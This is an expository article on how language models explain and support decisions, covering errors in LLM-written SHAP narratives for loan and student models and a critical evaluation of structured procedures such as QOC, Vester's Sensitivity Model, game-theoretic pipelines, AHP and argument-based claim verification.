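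Other errors arose when the facts did not seem to support the outcome. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then described strengths as weaknesses, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had a record of past difficulties. Such students were common partly because the study set the threshold for remedial classes at a predicted 10% risk of failing, so many of those assigned had few risk factors. GPT-4o mini also changed some facts. It wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few, and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

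GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of the men in the employment data but only 37% of the women. More of the women had one to five years of experience, which triggers the mistake, so removing gender from the prompt would not fix the disparity.

Omissions were rarer. The texts mentioned between 94% and almost 100% of the top three features, depending on the language model. But a single omission can matter a great deal. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan contributed by far the most to that prediction, but the written explanation never mentioned it. Instead, it attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and choice of a venture loan, although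 all three had lowered the predicted risk. This single case, from a very small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, gives no error rate. It does show that careful prompting doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, because the prompt had listed the main drivers and their signs.

Stronger language models make far fewer of these mistakes, and the rates will probably keep falling. For now, a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may send out worse explanations than one that pays for a leading model.

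### Checking the text against the table

When a language model puts an attribution into words, software can compare the text with the attribution. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) built a loop that does this. A language model extracts each feature's stated rank, sign and value from a draft. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and a language model revises the draft.

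He and Martens started with 100 drafts, 31 of which contained at least one error. That figure overstates the usual rate, because they chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. After two revisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, three texts still had reported errors. Some of the original errors reversed the direction of a feature's effect. For example, according to SHAP, a lack of family support raised one student's predicted chance of passing, but the draft said it lowered that chance.

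He and Martens also tried adding a language model as an editor to make the text flow better. With Claude, 28 texts had errors after the same two revisions, and the order of importance was less accurate than in the original drafts. The editor would suggest grouping similar features, or changing a feature's direction so that the story made more sense, perhaps because an accurate account of a statistical model doesn't make a good story.

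Smoother prose may not help the reader predict the model either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied models that answer questions about a passage. They asked another language model to predict each model's answer to a further question, with and without an explanation of its first answer. When the explanation was a fixed template quoting the most influential sentence in the passage, the share of exact predictions rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. It rose by only about 2 points when a language model had rewritten the attribution as one fluent sentence. The task was reading comprehension and the predictor was a language model, so the result may not carry over to people reading loan letters. Still, a bank could send "The amount you asked to borrow raised your risk the most" without using a language model. Pratama and Tseng recommend this kind of template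 as a fallback when a generated text fails an automatic check. A similar check would suit the closing summary that a language model writes in an analytical procedure.

Comparing ranks, signs and values cannot check everything in a narrative. One text in He and Martens' study tells a student that past failures reduce the chance of passing, "as a high number of failures indicates low educational engagement". The SHAP table has a number for past failures but nothing about engagement. The language model supplied that reason, which would pass the check. Such causal links distinguish a narrative from a list in words and are much of what makes it pleasant to read. They may be true of students in general, but SHAP provides no evidence that they describe how the predictive model works.

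### What a narrative inherits from the attribution

A letter can mislead even if every figure in it matches the SHAP table, because the language model works from the attribution and not from the credit model. He and Martens state that their measure assumes the SHAP values are faithful. By that measure, a letter is accurate even if it repeats a misleading value, such as the zero for a mortgage that decided the outcome.

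In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features overall but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. So "the main reason for our decision" can depend on which method the bank used, and the bank is unlikely to mention the method in its letter. Pratama and Tseng gave the language model only the top four features, which on average accounted for 72% of the total attribution for an applicant.

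Pratama and Tseng found that income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the other half. They treat this as a warning that the direction of an effect can be unstable, but the difference between applicants may be real, and they note that the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan. An applicant who reads "your income increased your risk" would not learn of that dependence.

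In Pratama and Tseng's most instructive example, the record of whether an applicant had defaulted before ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, so a letter based on the top four would leave it out. But the lender's own loan grade ranked second, and they point out that such a grade already reflects the applicant's credit history. Leaving out past defaults would accurately reflect how little the model used them directly, but an applicant whose past default had led to the poor grade would get the wrong idea of why the bank refused.

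## How does a language model work inside a fixed analytical procedure?

In Jansen and Pehlke's procedures, a language model supplies judgements, and ordinary code calculates the result from them. The model therefore contributes to the decision itself, whereas a bank that uses a model to word a refusal letter has already decided. Anyone can retrace the code's calculation exactly, so how much the decision record explains depends on how each procedure divides the work between the model and the code.

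### Two layers and a barrier

The design has a lower layer, the language model, and an upper layer containing the analytical procedures, which determine what the model has to supply and how its output is used. The model gets small tasks with a defined kind of output, such as a list of options, a score or an estimate of how strongly one factor influences another. The explainability barrier lies between the layers. If the model returns a score of 8, we can't see how it produced that score, but the record shows everything the code does with it.

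Moving work above the barrier means replacing the model's judgements with explicit calculations. Jansen and Pehlke name option generation, weighting and evaluation as candidates. In a loan decision, the model might read the application and rate its affordability from 0 to 10. The bank could instead define affordability as the share of income left after rent and instalments, and use code to turn that share into a score. Someone at the bank would still have to choose the formula, but anyone could inspect it, and it would be the same for every applicant.

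Completing this process would remove the language model and leave a readable formula of the kind Rudin recommends. Jansen and Pehlke keep the model because they want it to interpret free text and come up with ideas. They concede that their approach "cannot guarantee full transparency at the cognitive level of the LLM".

Most of the procedures use agents, meaning language models whose prompts give them a job or a point of view, such as that of a finance department or a group of residents. One model can serve as every agent. Pehlke and Jansen used GPT-5 for all the agents in their main test, although their design allows a different model for each step. Agents that share a model may miss the same things, so five of them are not equivalent to a panel of five people.

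### Question-Option-Criteria

Question-Option-Criteria (QOC) began as a notation for designers to set out the reasons behind a design. MacLean, Young and colleagues presented it in 1991 in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*. The questions were design issues, the options were possible answers, and the criteria were grounds for choosing between them. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, a solid line between an option and a criterion meant a positive assessment, and a dashed line meant a negative one.

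MacLean and colleagues wrote that their analysis "does not produce a record of the design process". Designers constructed the analysis alongside the product, to help them reason and to inform the people who would maintain the product later. In Jansen and Pehlke's version, by contrast, code calculates the winning option from the table.

Schmidt, Pehlke and Jansen took an intermediate step in 2024. According to Pehlke and Jansen's summary of that work, AI could take part in QOC by suggesting options and criteria to people, evaluating the options with them, or carrying out the whole analysis using several agents.

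When agents carry out the whole analysis, it runs as follows:

1. A person provides the question and some background.
2. Language-model agents, each with the perspective of one stakeholder, propose options and criteria.
3. The system merges the proposals into one list. Recognising that "affordability" and "monthly burden" are the same concern takes a judgement about meaning, which is work for a language model.
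4. The agents give each criterion a weight and score each option on each criterion.
5. Code calculates a total for each option and selects the highest.
6. Code can also flag unusual scores and work out which criteria influenced the result most.

If the third step misses an overlap, the total counts the same concern twice, and the arithmetic will still be correct.

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, give the formula for the fifth step:

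S(k) = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ × ē(k, j)

S(k) is the total for option k. For each criterion j, w̄ⱼ is the average weight the agents gave it, and ē(k, j) is the average score they gave option k on that criterion.

The published formula averages the weights and scores separately, so an agent that gives benefit almost no weight affects the average benefit score as much as one that gives it nearly all the weight. Suppose one agent gives benefit a weight of 0.9 and risk 0.1, and scores an option 9 on benefit and 5 on risk. A second agent gives benefit 0.1 and risk 0.9, and scores the option 3 and 5. The formula multiplies the average weights of 0.5 by the average scores of 6 and 5, for a total of 5.5. If each agent had first calculated its own total, the results would have been 8.6 and 4.8, with an average of 6.7. Averaging separately is a choice about how to combine opinions, and readers can see that choice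 in the record.

Jansen and Verdot designed their version for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote on how to use shared funds. The question is usually whether to support a proposal, so the options are yes and no. Members can also fix the criteria and weights in advance, so the agents supply only the scores. Jansen and Verdot envisage three stages of automation. At first people give the scores, then agents give the scores and people make the final decision, and eventually the agents' result is the decision.

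Their software can discount scores far from the average to protect the vote against manipulation. An agent's outlying score may be a mistake, or that agent may be the only one whose role led it to detect a problem. Jansen and Pehlke therefore treat extreme responses as worth investigating.

### A worked example

Suppose a council has to choose between two heating systems for a school. The criteria are benefit, cost and risk, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model scores each system from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A higher score is always better, so a cheap system scores high on cost and a safe one scores high on risk.

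| Criterion | Weight | A's score | Weight × score | B's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 6.2 | | 6.3 |

Option B beats option A by 6.3 to 6.2, and the record shows why. B loses 1.0 point to A on benefit but gains 0.9 on cost and 0.2 on risk. The council can also try its own weights without running the model again.

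These contributions are exact because the effect of one score in a weighted sum never depends on another score. In the loan example, SHAP gave the mortgage a value of zero because its effect depended on income. Such dependence cannot occur in the weighted sum, but it can occur while the language model is assigning the scores.

The lack of interactions also limits what QOC can represent, because a high enough score for benefit can make up for a terrible score for risk. A council that would never install a dangerous system needs a separate rule to exclude such systems.

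The record doesn't show why A got 8 for benefit. The model may have given lower heating bills as the reason, but that reason comes from the same hidden computation as the 8. The weights have the same problem if the model supplied them. The table shows that benefit counts for half of the total, but not why it should. It also doesn't show why the model proposed only these two systems, or why noise is not a criterion. The margin is only 0.1, so any of these inputs could have decided the outcome.

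### Arithmetic inside the model

Code does the sums in the layered design, but a language model can also write them out itself. In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained models to perform all of QOC in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Jansen trained five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, on QOC analyses that the largest version had helped generate, then tested each on 100 questions.

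| Parameters in the model | Questions with every calculation right | Option totals that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2 of 100 | 4% |
| 2 billion | 15 of 100 | 64% |
| 4 billion | 65 of 100 | 89% |
| 9 billion | 87 of 100 | 97% |
| 27 billion | 95 of 100 | 99% |

The largest model was nearly reliable, but code would not make these errors. A reader with a calculator can find the mistakes, so the tables are still more useful than an answer alone. But when a wrong total makes the wrong option win, the decision no longer follows from the recorded scores and weights.

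Jansen and Pehlke had described this kind of training as a long-term goal, hoping it would make models' reasoning more explainable. It conflicts with their other goal of moving work above the barrier, because it puts the arithmetic back inside the model. Having code recalculate the totals from the trained model's written scores would resolve the conflict.

### Vester's Sensitivity Model

Some problems do not come with a list of options. Frederic Vester's Sensitivity Model, which goes back to a 1980 study on ecological planning, is a method for situations in which many factors influence each other and someone wants to know where to intervene. Pehlke and Jansen divide it up like this:

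1. The language model turns the user's description into a definition of the system, with a goal, boundaries and at least five stakeholders.
2. An agent for each stakeholder proposes three to five factors.
3. Another agent merges near-duplicates and records which factors it merged.
4. The language model rates how strongly each factor influences each of the others, from 0 to 3, and adds a plus or minus sign.
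5. Code adds up the ratings, gives each factor a role and looks for feedback loops.
6. The language model interprets the results and recommends the best point of intervention.

In the fourth step, the language model rates each factor's influence on another from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 means no influence, and 1 means that a change in the first factor has only a weak effect on the second. At 2, the first factor must change a lot to produce a comparable change in the second, and at 3, even a small change has a large effect. The sign is positive if an increase in the first factor raises the second and negative if it lowers it. Vester's method works with 10 to 20 factors. Twenty factors form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so the code's calculations may depend on 380 ratings from the language model. A single agent, instructed to imitate a round table of stakeholders, supplies them all.

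The following table has invented ratings for a company that ships clothes to its shops. Each number shows how strongly the factor on the left influences the factor at the top.

| | Fuel price | Freight cost per item | Orders | Warehouse space | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Freight cost per item | 0 | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Orders | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Warehouse space | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
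| Passive sum | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | |

A factor's active sum is its row total, which measures how strongly it influences the others. Its passive sum is its column total, which measures how strongly the others influence it. The sums in the example use absolute values, because influences of +3 and −3 would otherwise cancel out and make a powerful factor look unimportant.

Code compares each sum with the average, which is 2.75 here for both kinds. This gives four roles:

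- Fuel price is *active*: its active sum is above average and its passive sum is not.
- Freight cost is *critical*, because both of its sums are above average.
- Orders are *reactive*, with only the passive sum above average.
- Warehouse space is *buffering*, with neither sum above average.

The dividing line is an average over all factors, so changing one rating moves it for every factor. The roles also don't show which factors the company controls. A clothing company cannot set the price of fuel, even if fuel price is an active factor and so looks like a good place to intervene.

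The code uses the signs of the links to classify each feedback loop. A loop with an even number of negative links is labeled positive, which means it reinforces changes, while a loop with an odd number is labeled negative, which means it counteracts them. For example, a higher freight cost reduces orders, and more orders reduce the freight cost per item, so both links are negative. Together they form a reinforcing loop, in which rising costs reduce orders and fewer orders raise the cost per item further.

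Vester's full method continues with partial scenarios and a simulation, which Pehlke and Jansen left out because they regard the influence ratings and roles as the core of the method. Their code therefore never tests what an intervention would do. Code assigns the roles, but the language model chooses which intervention to recommend, under instructions to base every claim on the calculated roles, links and loops.

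### Games with simultaneous moves

Game theory deals with decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else does. In a normal-form game, the players choose at the same time. The language model reads a description of the situation, identifies two players and their objectives, and sets a unit and a range for the payoffs. It proposes up to ten strategies for each player. Then it fills in a payoff matrix with one number per player for every pair of strategies. If each player has ten strategies, the matrix has 100 pairs and the model supplies 200 payoffs.

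In a small example, two supermarkets, A and B, can each keep or cut their prices. The first number in each cell is A's profit in millions, and the second is B's.

| | B keeps prices | B cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps prices | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A cuts prices | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Code now checks for each cell whether either supermarket could earn more by changing only its own strategy. If neither could, the cell is a Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium here is the cell where both cut prices, since a supermarket that returned to its old prices alone would earn 2 instead of 3. Cutting prices is also a dominant strategy, which means it earns more whatever the other supermarket does.

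Both supermarkets would be better off if neither cut prices. The code shows this by listing the Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which no player can gain unless the other loses. Every outcome except the equilibrium qualifies.

These conclusions follow mathematically from the matrix, but the matrix consists of the model's estimates. If the model had estimated the profit from undercutting a rival at 4 million instead of 7, keeping prices would have been an equilibrium too. The definition of an equilibrium is no basis for choosing between the two. In Pehlke and Jansen's pipeline, a language model writes the practical recommendation after the code has finished, so the model would have to choose.

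### Games with moves in turn

In a sequential game, players move in turn, and the possible sequences of moves form a tree. The language model first writes a short persona for each player, such as a chief executive deciding whether to enter a market. Agents with these personas then build the tree. At each point, the agent whose turn it is proposes one to three actions, or ends the game if the matter is settled. The user sets a maximum number of moves. With three actions at each of four moves, the tree has 3⁴ = 81 endings.

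A separate, neutral agent reads the path to each ending and assigns each player a payoff with a brief reason. Code then works backwards from the endings, a method called backward induction.

Suppose a new company can enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the established company can start a price war or share the market.

| Course of events | New company's payoff | Established company's payoff |
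|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 10 |
| Enters, price war | −2 | 2 |
| Enters, shared market | 4 | 5 |

The code starts with the last move. The established company would get 5 from sharing and 2 from a price war, so it would share. The new company then compares 4 for entering with 0 for staying out, and enters. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best one from every point in the tree, even points the game never reaches. This rules out empty threats. The established company might threaten a price war to keep the new company out, but once the new company had entered, the established company would earn less from a price war than from sharing.

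The personas have less influence than the format suggests. They affect which actions appear in the tree, but the code chooses among those actions, using payoffs that another agent assigned. The agent playing the new company therefore never decides whether to enter. The code also can't choose an action that neither persona suggested, such as a licensing deal.

### Risk scoring

Jansen and Pehlke also describe a procedure for managing project risks. Agents with technical, organisational, financial and legal perspectives each list what could go wrong. After the lists are merged, every agent rates the probability and impact of each risk. Code can combine these ratings into scores and rank the risks.

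Jansen and Pehlke leave open which formula combines the probability and impact ratings, and the choice can change the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, a late delivery might be rated 4 for probability and 2 for impact, and a data breach 1 and 5. Multiplying the ratings, which is common practice, gives 8 for the delivery and 5 for the breach. Adding them gives 6 for both. A company that fears rare disasters may not want either formula, since neither ranks the breach higher. The code will apply any formula consistently, whether or not it suits the company, so the company still needs a reason for its choice.

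For this procedure, Jansen and Pehlke suggest training the model on relevant material or connecting it to software that retrieves project documents and adds them to the prompt. The ratings would then be based on current information about the project. They acknowledge that retrieval can also bring in outdated or biased documents. Retrieval also does not show how the model gets from a document to a rating.

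### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

In QOC, the model can directly assign benefit a weight of 0.5. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, derives the weights from simpler judgements and checks whether those judgements are consistent. Jansen and Pehlke do not include AHP among their procedures, but *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) combines it with language models.

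AHP compares the criteria in pairs. A score of 1 means that the two criteria are equally important, and a 9 means that the first is overwhelmingly more important. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if cost scores 3 against risk, risk scores 1/3 against cost. The scores form a matrix in which the entry aᵢⱼ estimates wᵢ/wⱼ, the ratio of the weights of criteria i and j.

Han and colleagues had law students complete such matrices by hand, as a standard for the models. One group compared three criteria for sorting passages from court decisions:

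| | Consistent wording | Precision | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent wording | 1 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| Precision | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Subject | 7 | 5 | 1 |

To find the weights, divide each entry by the total of its column and then take the average of each row:

wᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ ( aᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖⱼ )

Here n is the number of criteria. The first column adds up to 13, so its entries become 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54. Doing the same for the other columns and averaging across them gives 0.07 for consistent wording, 0.23 for precision and 0.70 for subject.

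But the students' judgements do not fit together. They rated subject five times as important as precision, and precision five times as important as consistent wording. Subject should then be 25 times as important as consistent wording, yet they entered 7. AHP measures such conflicts with three formulas:

λ = (1/n) × Σᵢ ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wⱼ ) / wᵢ

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

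If the judgements agree perfectly, λ equals n and the ratio is zero. The random index is the typical consistency index of a randomly filled matrix, which is 0.58 for three criteria. For the students' matrix, λ is about 3.19, which gives a consistency index of 0.09 and a ratio of 0.16. AHP requires a ratio below 0.1, so the group would have to revise its comparisons. People are often inconsistent too. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of 20 sets of student annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

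A low ratio is not evidence that the judgements are right. Someone who entered 1 for every comparison would get a ratio of zero, and so would someone who ranked the criteria in exactly the wrong order but kept the proportions consistent.

The weight formula that Han and colleagues print for their agents divides by row totals instead of column totals. On the students' matrix, it would give weights of 0.70 to consistent wording and 0.07 to subject, the reverse of what the students meant. A reader can find this mistake with a calculator because the formula is explicit, but a similar mistake inside a language model would be much harder to find.

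After deriving the weights, AHP compares the options in the same way under each criterion and calculates a weighted sum, as in QOC. Han and colleagues' prompts leave the whole procedure to the language model, although it could supply just the comparisons and code could do the rest. One version describes all the steps in a single prompt. Another uses three successive prompts, the last of which instructs the model to calculate the final scores and select the best option.

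A third version uses a separate agent for each step. The last agent receives the options and the weights and is instructed to identify the best option and briefly explain the choice. Its prompt doesn't require a score for each option, so the agent can ignore the weights. None of the prompts requires a consistency ratio either. The output looks like an AHP analysis, but the procedure lacks the deterministic steps that would make the answer follow from the comparisons.

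### Arguments instead of criteria

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that judges whether a claim is true. Like Jansen and Pehlke's system, it keeps the calculation outside the model, but it weighs arguments instead of scoring options. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In a separate prompt, the model is asked to rate how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100%. A fixed rule then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

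The rule starts with a base score b for the claim. If s is the strength of the support and a is the strength of the attack, then

strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least as large as a

strength = b − b × (a − s), if a is larger

If the supporting side is stronger, the claim's score moves from its base score towards 1. If the attacking side is stronger, it moves towards 0. The bigger the difference in strength, the further the score moves. If one side has several arguments with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, their combined strength is 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … Two arguments of strength 0.5 together have a strength of 0.75. That is reasonable for two separate arguments, but two wordings of the same argument would also get 0.75, much as overlapping criteria count twice in QOC. Arguments can have their own supporting and attacking arguments, and the code then calculates the outermost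 ones first.

An argument gives the reader more to dispute than a bare score of 8. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious argument against it a strength of 0.9. Lowering that number to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues proved that strengthening a supporting argument never weakens the claim and adding an attacking argument never strengthens it, so a user always knows the direction of such a correction. With QOC, the user also knows the size of the change, because raising a score by one point raises the total by exactly the criterion's weight. With either method, the correction applies to one decision and leaves the language model unchanged, so the model may give the same fallacy a 0.9 again.

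The base score can affect the result more than the arguments do. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model rated the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, and the rule returned 0.75. A neutral base score of 0.5 would have given 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. A result of 0.75 implies a base score of about 0.71, which in this version of the system is the model's own confidence in the claim. The two arguments together raised that score by only about 0.04.

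Freedman and colleagues also tested a version that always starts from 0.5, so that the arguments alone determine the verdict. The record then explains the verdict more completely, but the verdicts were usually less accurate than when the system started from the model's unexplained confidence.

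## Do these procedures reach the conclusions that people reach?

Jansen and Pehlke compared three of their procedures with existing human work: a series of votes, a published systems analysis and an account of how a political crisis unfolded. They conclude that the procedures can reproduce "human-level decision logic". High agreement is weak evidence for this if a much cruder method would have agreed just as often, so each result has to be compared with the score such a method would have achieved.

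### Votes on 102 investment proposals

Jansen and Pehlke tested QOC on 102 investment proposals from a DAO, an online organisation whose members had voted to approve 70 and reject 32. Seven language models each applied the procedure to all 102. The counts and the models' costs in this table come from Jansen and Pehlke, while the agreement and kappa columns and the last two rows are calculated from their counts.

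| Model | Both approved | Only the DAO approved | Only the model approved | Both rejected | Agreement | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-20b | 70 | 0 | 27 | 5 | 75 | 0.20 | 270 |
| OSS-120b | 63 | 7 | 24 | 8 | 71 | 0.18 | 247 |
| GPT-4-mini | 56 | 14 | 20 | 12 | 68 | 0.18 | 214 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 36 | 34 | 12 | 20 | 56 | 0.12 | 154 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 36 | 34 | 10 | 22 | 58 | 0.17 | 134 |
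| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 38 | 8 | 24 | 56 | 0.17 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 46 | 3 | 29 | 53 | 0.18 | 76 |
| Approve everything | 70 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 320 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 70 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |

GPT-5, which did best on Jansen and Pehlke's cost measure, agreed with the members on 53 of the 102 proposals. Approving every proposal would have matched the members on 70. Only the two OSS models did better, one with 75 matches and the other with 71, and OSS-20b did so by approving 97 proposals.

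Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would come about by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if two parties agree no more often than they would by deciding independently, each with its own approval rate. GPT-5 approved 26% of the proposals and the members approved 69%, so independent decisions would have agreed about 41.2% of the time. They actually agreed 52.0% of the time, which is 10.8 points higher out of a possible 58.8, so kappa is 0.18. The seven models differed widely in how many proposals they approved, from 27 for GPT-5 to 97 for OSS-20b, but they were similarly weak at picking out the ones the members liked, with kappas between 0.12 and 0.20.

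Jansen and Pehlke applied McNemar's test, and GPT-4-mini was the only model whose decisions did not differ significantly from the members'. But this test only checks whether a model's disagreements lean in one direction. GPT-4-mini rejected 14 proposals that the members had approved and approved 20 that they had rejected, which is even enough to pass. A model that approved all 32 proposals the members rejected and rejected 32 they approved would pass more easily, despite disagreeing 64 times. OSS-20b agreed with the members most often but failed badly, because all 27 of its disagreements were in the same direction.

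The cost function assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a proposal the members approved and 10 to approving one they rejected, because Jansen and Pehlke consider misspent funds much worse than a missed opportunity. GPT-5 has the lowest total cost of the seven models, at 76, but rejecting all 102 proposals would give a total of only 70. The weight of 10 is an assumption, and GPT-5 would do better than either rejecting or approving every proposal with a weight between about 1.6 and 8.

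GPT-5's approvals were somewhat informative. The members had also approved 24 of the 27 proposals it accepted, compared with about 18 or 19 expected in a random selection of 27. Its rejections were much less reliable, since the members had approved 46 of the 75 proposals it rejected. An organisation might use such a model to draw up a shortlist, but if it let the model decide, it would lose most of the projects its members wanted.

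Jansen and Pehlke conclude that larger models decide in a more conservative and risk-aware way within QOC. The table supports "conservative", but "risk-aware" would require evidence that the rejected proposals were riskier. The data contain only the votes, not the projects' outcomes, so they don't show which decisions were right. Some of GPT-5's 46 rejections may have been good advice.

### A Swedish logistics study

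To evaluate Vester's method, Pehlke and Jansen used a 2012 study by the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute on shipping clothes from China to the Nordic countries. They ran their pipeline 100 times with GPT-5, giving the model a short description of the route but none of the 26 factors in the human analysis. Software then converted the factor names into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and counted a human factor as found if its similarity to at least one of the model's factors was 0.5 or higher.

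An average run found 55.5% of the factors: 62.9% of the 18 factors about the transport system and 38.8% of the eight company factors that came from a later workshop with managers. Fuel prices, for example, appeared in almost every run, while the company's image appeared much less often. The prompt gave the model little reason to mention the company factors.

This measure makes it easy for the pipeline to score well. One broad factor from the model could match several human ones, and proposing factors that the human analysts had left out did not lower a run's score, so a long list had an advantage. Pehlke and Jansen do not report how many matches they would have got by asking GPT-5 to list things that affect clothing transport.

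When a run found a factor, the role it assigned matched the human analysts' choice in 56.6% of cases. An average run found about 14 of the 26 factors and gave about eight of those the same role as the analysts did. The roles matter more than the names because the final recommendation depends on them. If both analyses list freight cost, but one treats it as a lever and the other as something that merely reacts, the company will get different advice.

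Pehlke and Jansen reply that small changes in the influence ratings can legitimately shift a factor's role, and that two human workshops might also disagree. This is plausible, but they had only one human study, so nobody can tell whether a second group of people would have assigned the same roles 57% of the time or 90%.

Pehlke and Jansen also had GPT-5 Thinking grade every run, along with a reconstruction of the human study, on eight criteria worth up to 100 points in total. The runs scored 92.97 on average and the human study scored 93. They call the judge impartial and cite research in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences in more than 80% of cases. But a GPT-5 model was grading GPT-5's work, and it may favour analyses that resemble its own.

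One score looks too lenient. The judge gave the runs an average of 11.18 out of 14 points for scenario design, even though the pipeline skips Vester's partial scenarios. The judge may have credited the phased plan in the closing recommendations instead.

The near-identical totals do not show that the runs reached the human conclusions either. The runs assigned a different role to more than four in ten of the factors they had found, but this hardly affected their grades. The rubric measures whether an analysis has clear boundaries, a full set of factors and usable recommendations, and two analyses can meet all these criteria and still recommend different things.

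Pehlke and Jansen also tried the pipeline on Canada's housing crisis. It identified levers such as public land, faster permits and modular construction, which resembled the plans of Build Canada Homes, a federal agency launched in September 2025. GPT-5's training data ended a year earlier, so the model cannot have copied those plans, but it may have picked up the same ideas from earlier public debate. Pehlke and Jansen observe that language models already mention zoning policies and labour shortages when asked directly, though without setting priorities.

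### The Cuban missile crisis

Jansen and Pehlke tested the sequential game on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles on the island. The correct sequence, which they took from a published game-theoretic history, has four steps: a naval blockade with a public warning, public protest combined with private willingness to negotiate, an exchange of assurances, and the withdrawal of the missiles.

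They ran the game 60 times with a limit of four moves. In each run, backward induction selected one path through the tree, and GPT-5 Thinking labelled every step on it as escalation, signalling, de-escalation or waiting. The paths had four steps in 43 runs and three in the other 17. Combining the two groups gives these results:

| Step | Label in the historical account | Runs with the same label |
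|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escalation | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| 2 | Signalling | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| 3 | De-escalation | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| 4 | De-escalation | 43 of 43 (100%) |

The overall path counted as de-escalation in 56 of 60 runs (93.3%). Jansen and Pehlke conclude that the game reliably reproduces the outcome and mirrors the reasoning typical of such a process.

The outcome matches, but a program that ended every crisis peacefully would have scored 100%. GPT-5 had almost certainly read how this crisis ended, since it is among the best known of the twentieth century. If the evaluating agent gives nuclear war a very low payoff for both sides, backward induction will avoid it whenever the tree offers an alternative, regardless of the intermediate moves.

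The claim about reasoning depends on the intermediate steps, where the match was between 40% and 53%. Jansen and Pehlke attribute the variation to the many plausible continuations that a short prompt allows. They may well be right, but the runs still usually reached the peaceful ending by a different route from the historical one. A more demanding test would include both crises that ended in war and crises that did not, and use events too recent to be in the model's training data.

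### The Analytic Hierarchy Process on legal questions

Han and colleagues tested the same models with and without AHP on 60 questions, 15 from each of four legal tasks. In one task, the model decides whether a contract, such as one for the sale of a microwave, falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American commercial rules, or under common law. In another, it identifies which of seven functions a paragraph from a court decision serves. The table gives the share of correct answers.

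| Version | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AHP | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| AHP in one prompt | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| AHP in three successive prompts | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate agents with fixed roles | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Agents created by a coordinating agent | – | – | 65.0% | 81.7% |

In Han and colleagues' results, 12 of the 14 combinations of a model with a version of AHP did worse than the same model without AHP, although they write that their method significantly improves alignment with expert judgements. With fixed agents, Mistral's number of correct answers fell by almost half. In the best case, AHP raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 73.3% to 81.7%.

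The best result was five more correct answers out of 60, which could be chance. All of the net gain came from classifying paragraphs, where GPT-4o-mini went from seven correct answers to 12. In this version, a coordinating agent receives the AHP instructions and creates other agents to help it. Han and colleagues did not test such a team without AHP, so the improvement may have come from the extra agents rather than AHP.

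A second experiment had equally mixed results. Two models had to put the top ten universities from two published rankings back in order, with and without AHP. AHP brought the order closer to the official one in two of the four cases and moved it further away in the other two. In three cases, AHP changed the number of correctly ordered pairs by only one or two out of 45. In the fourth, Qwen on the U.S. News ranking, it put five more pairs in the right order.

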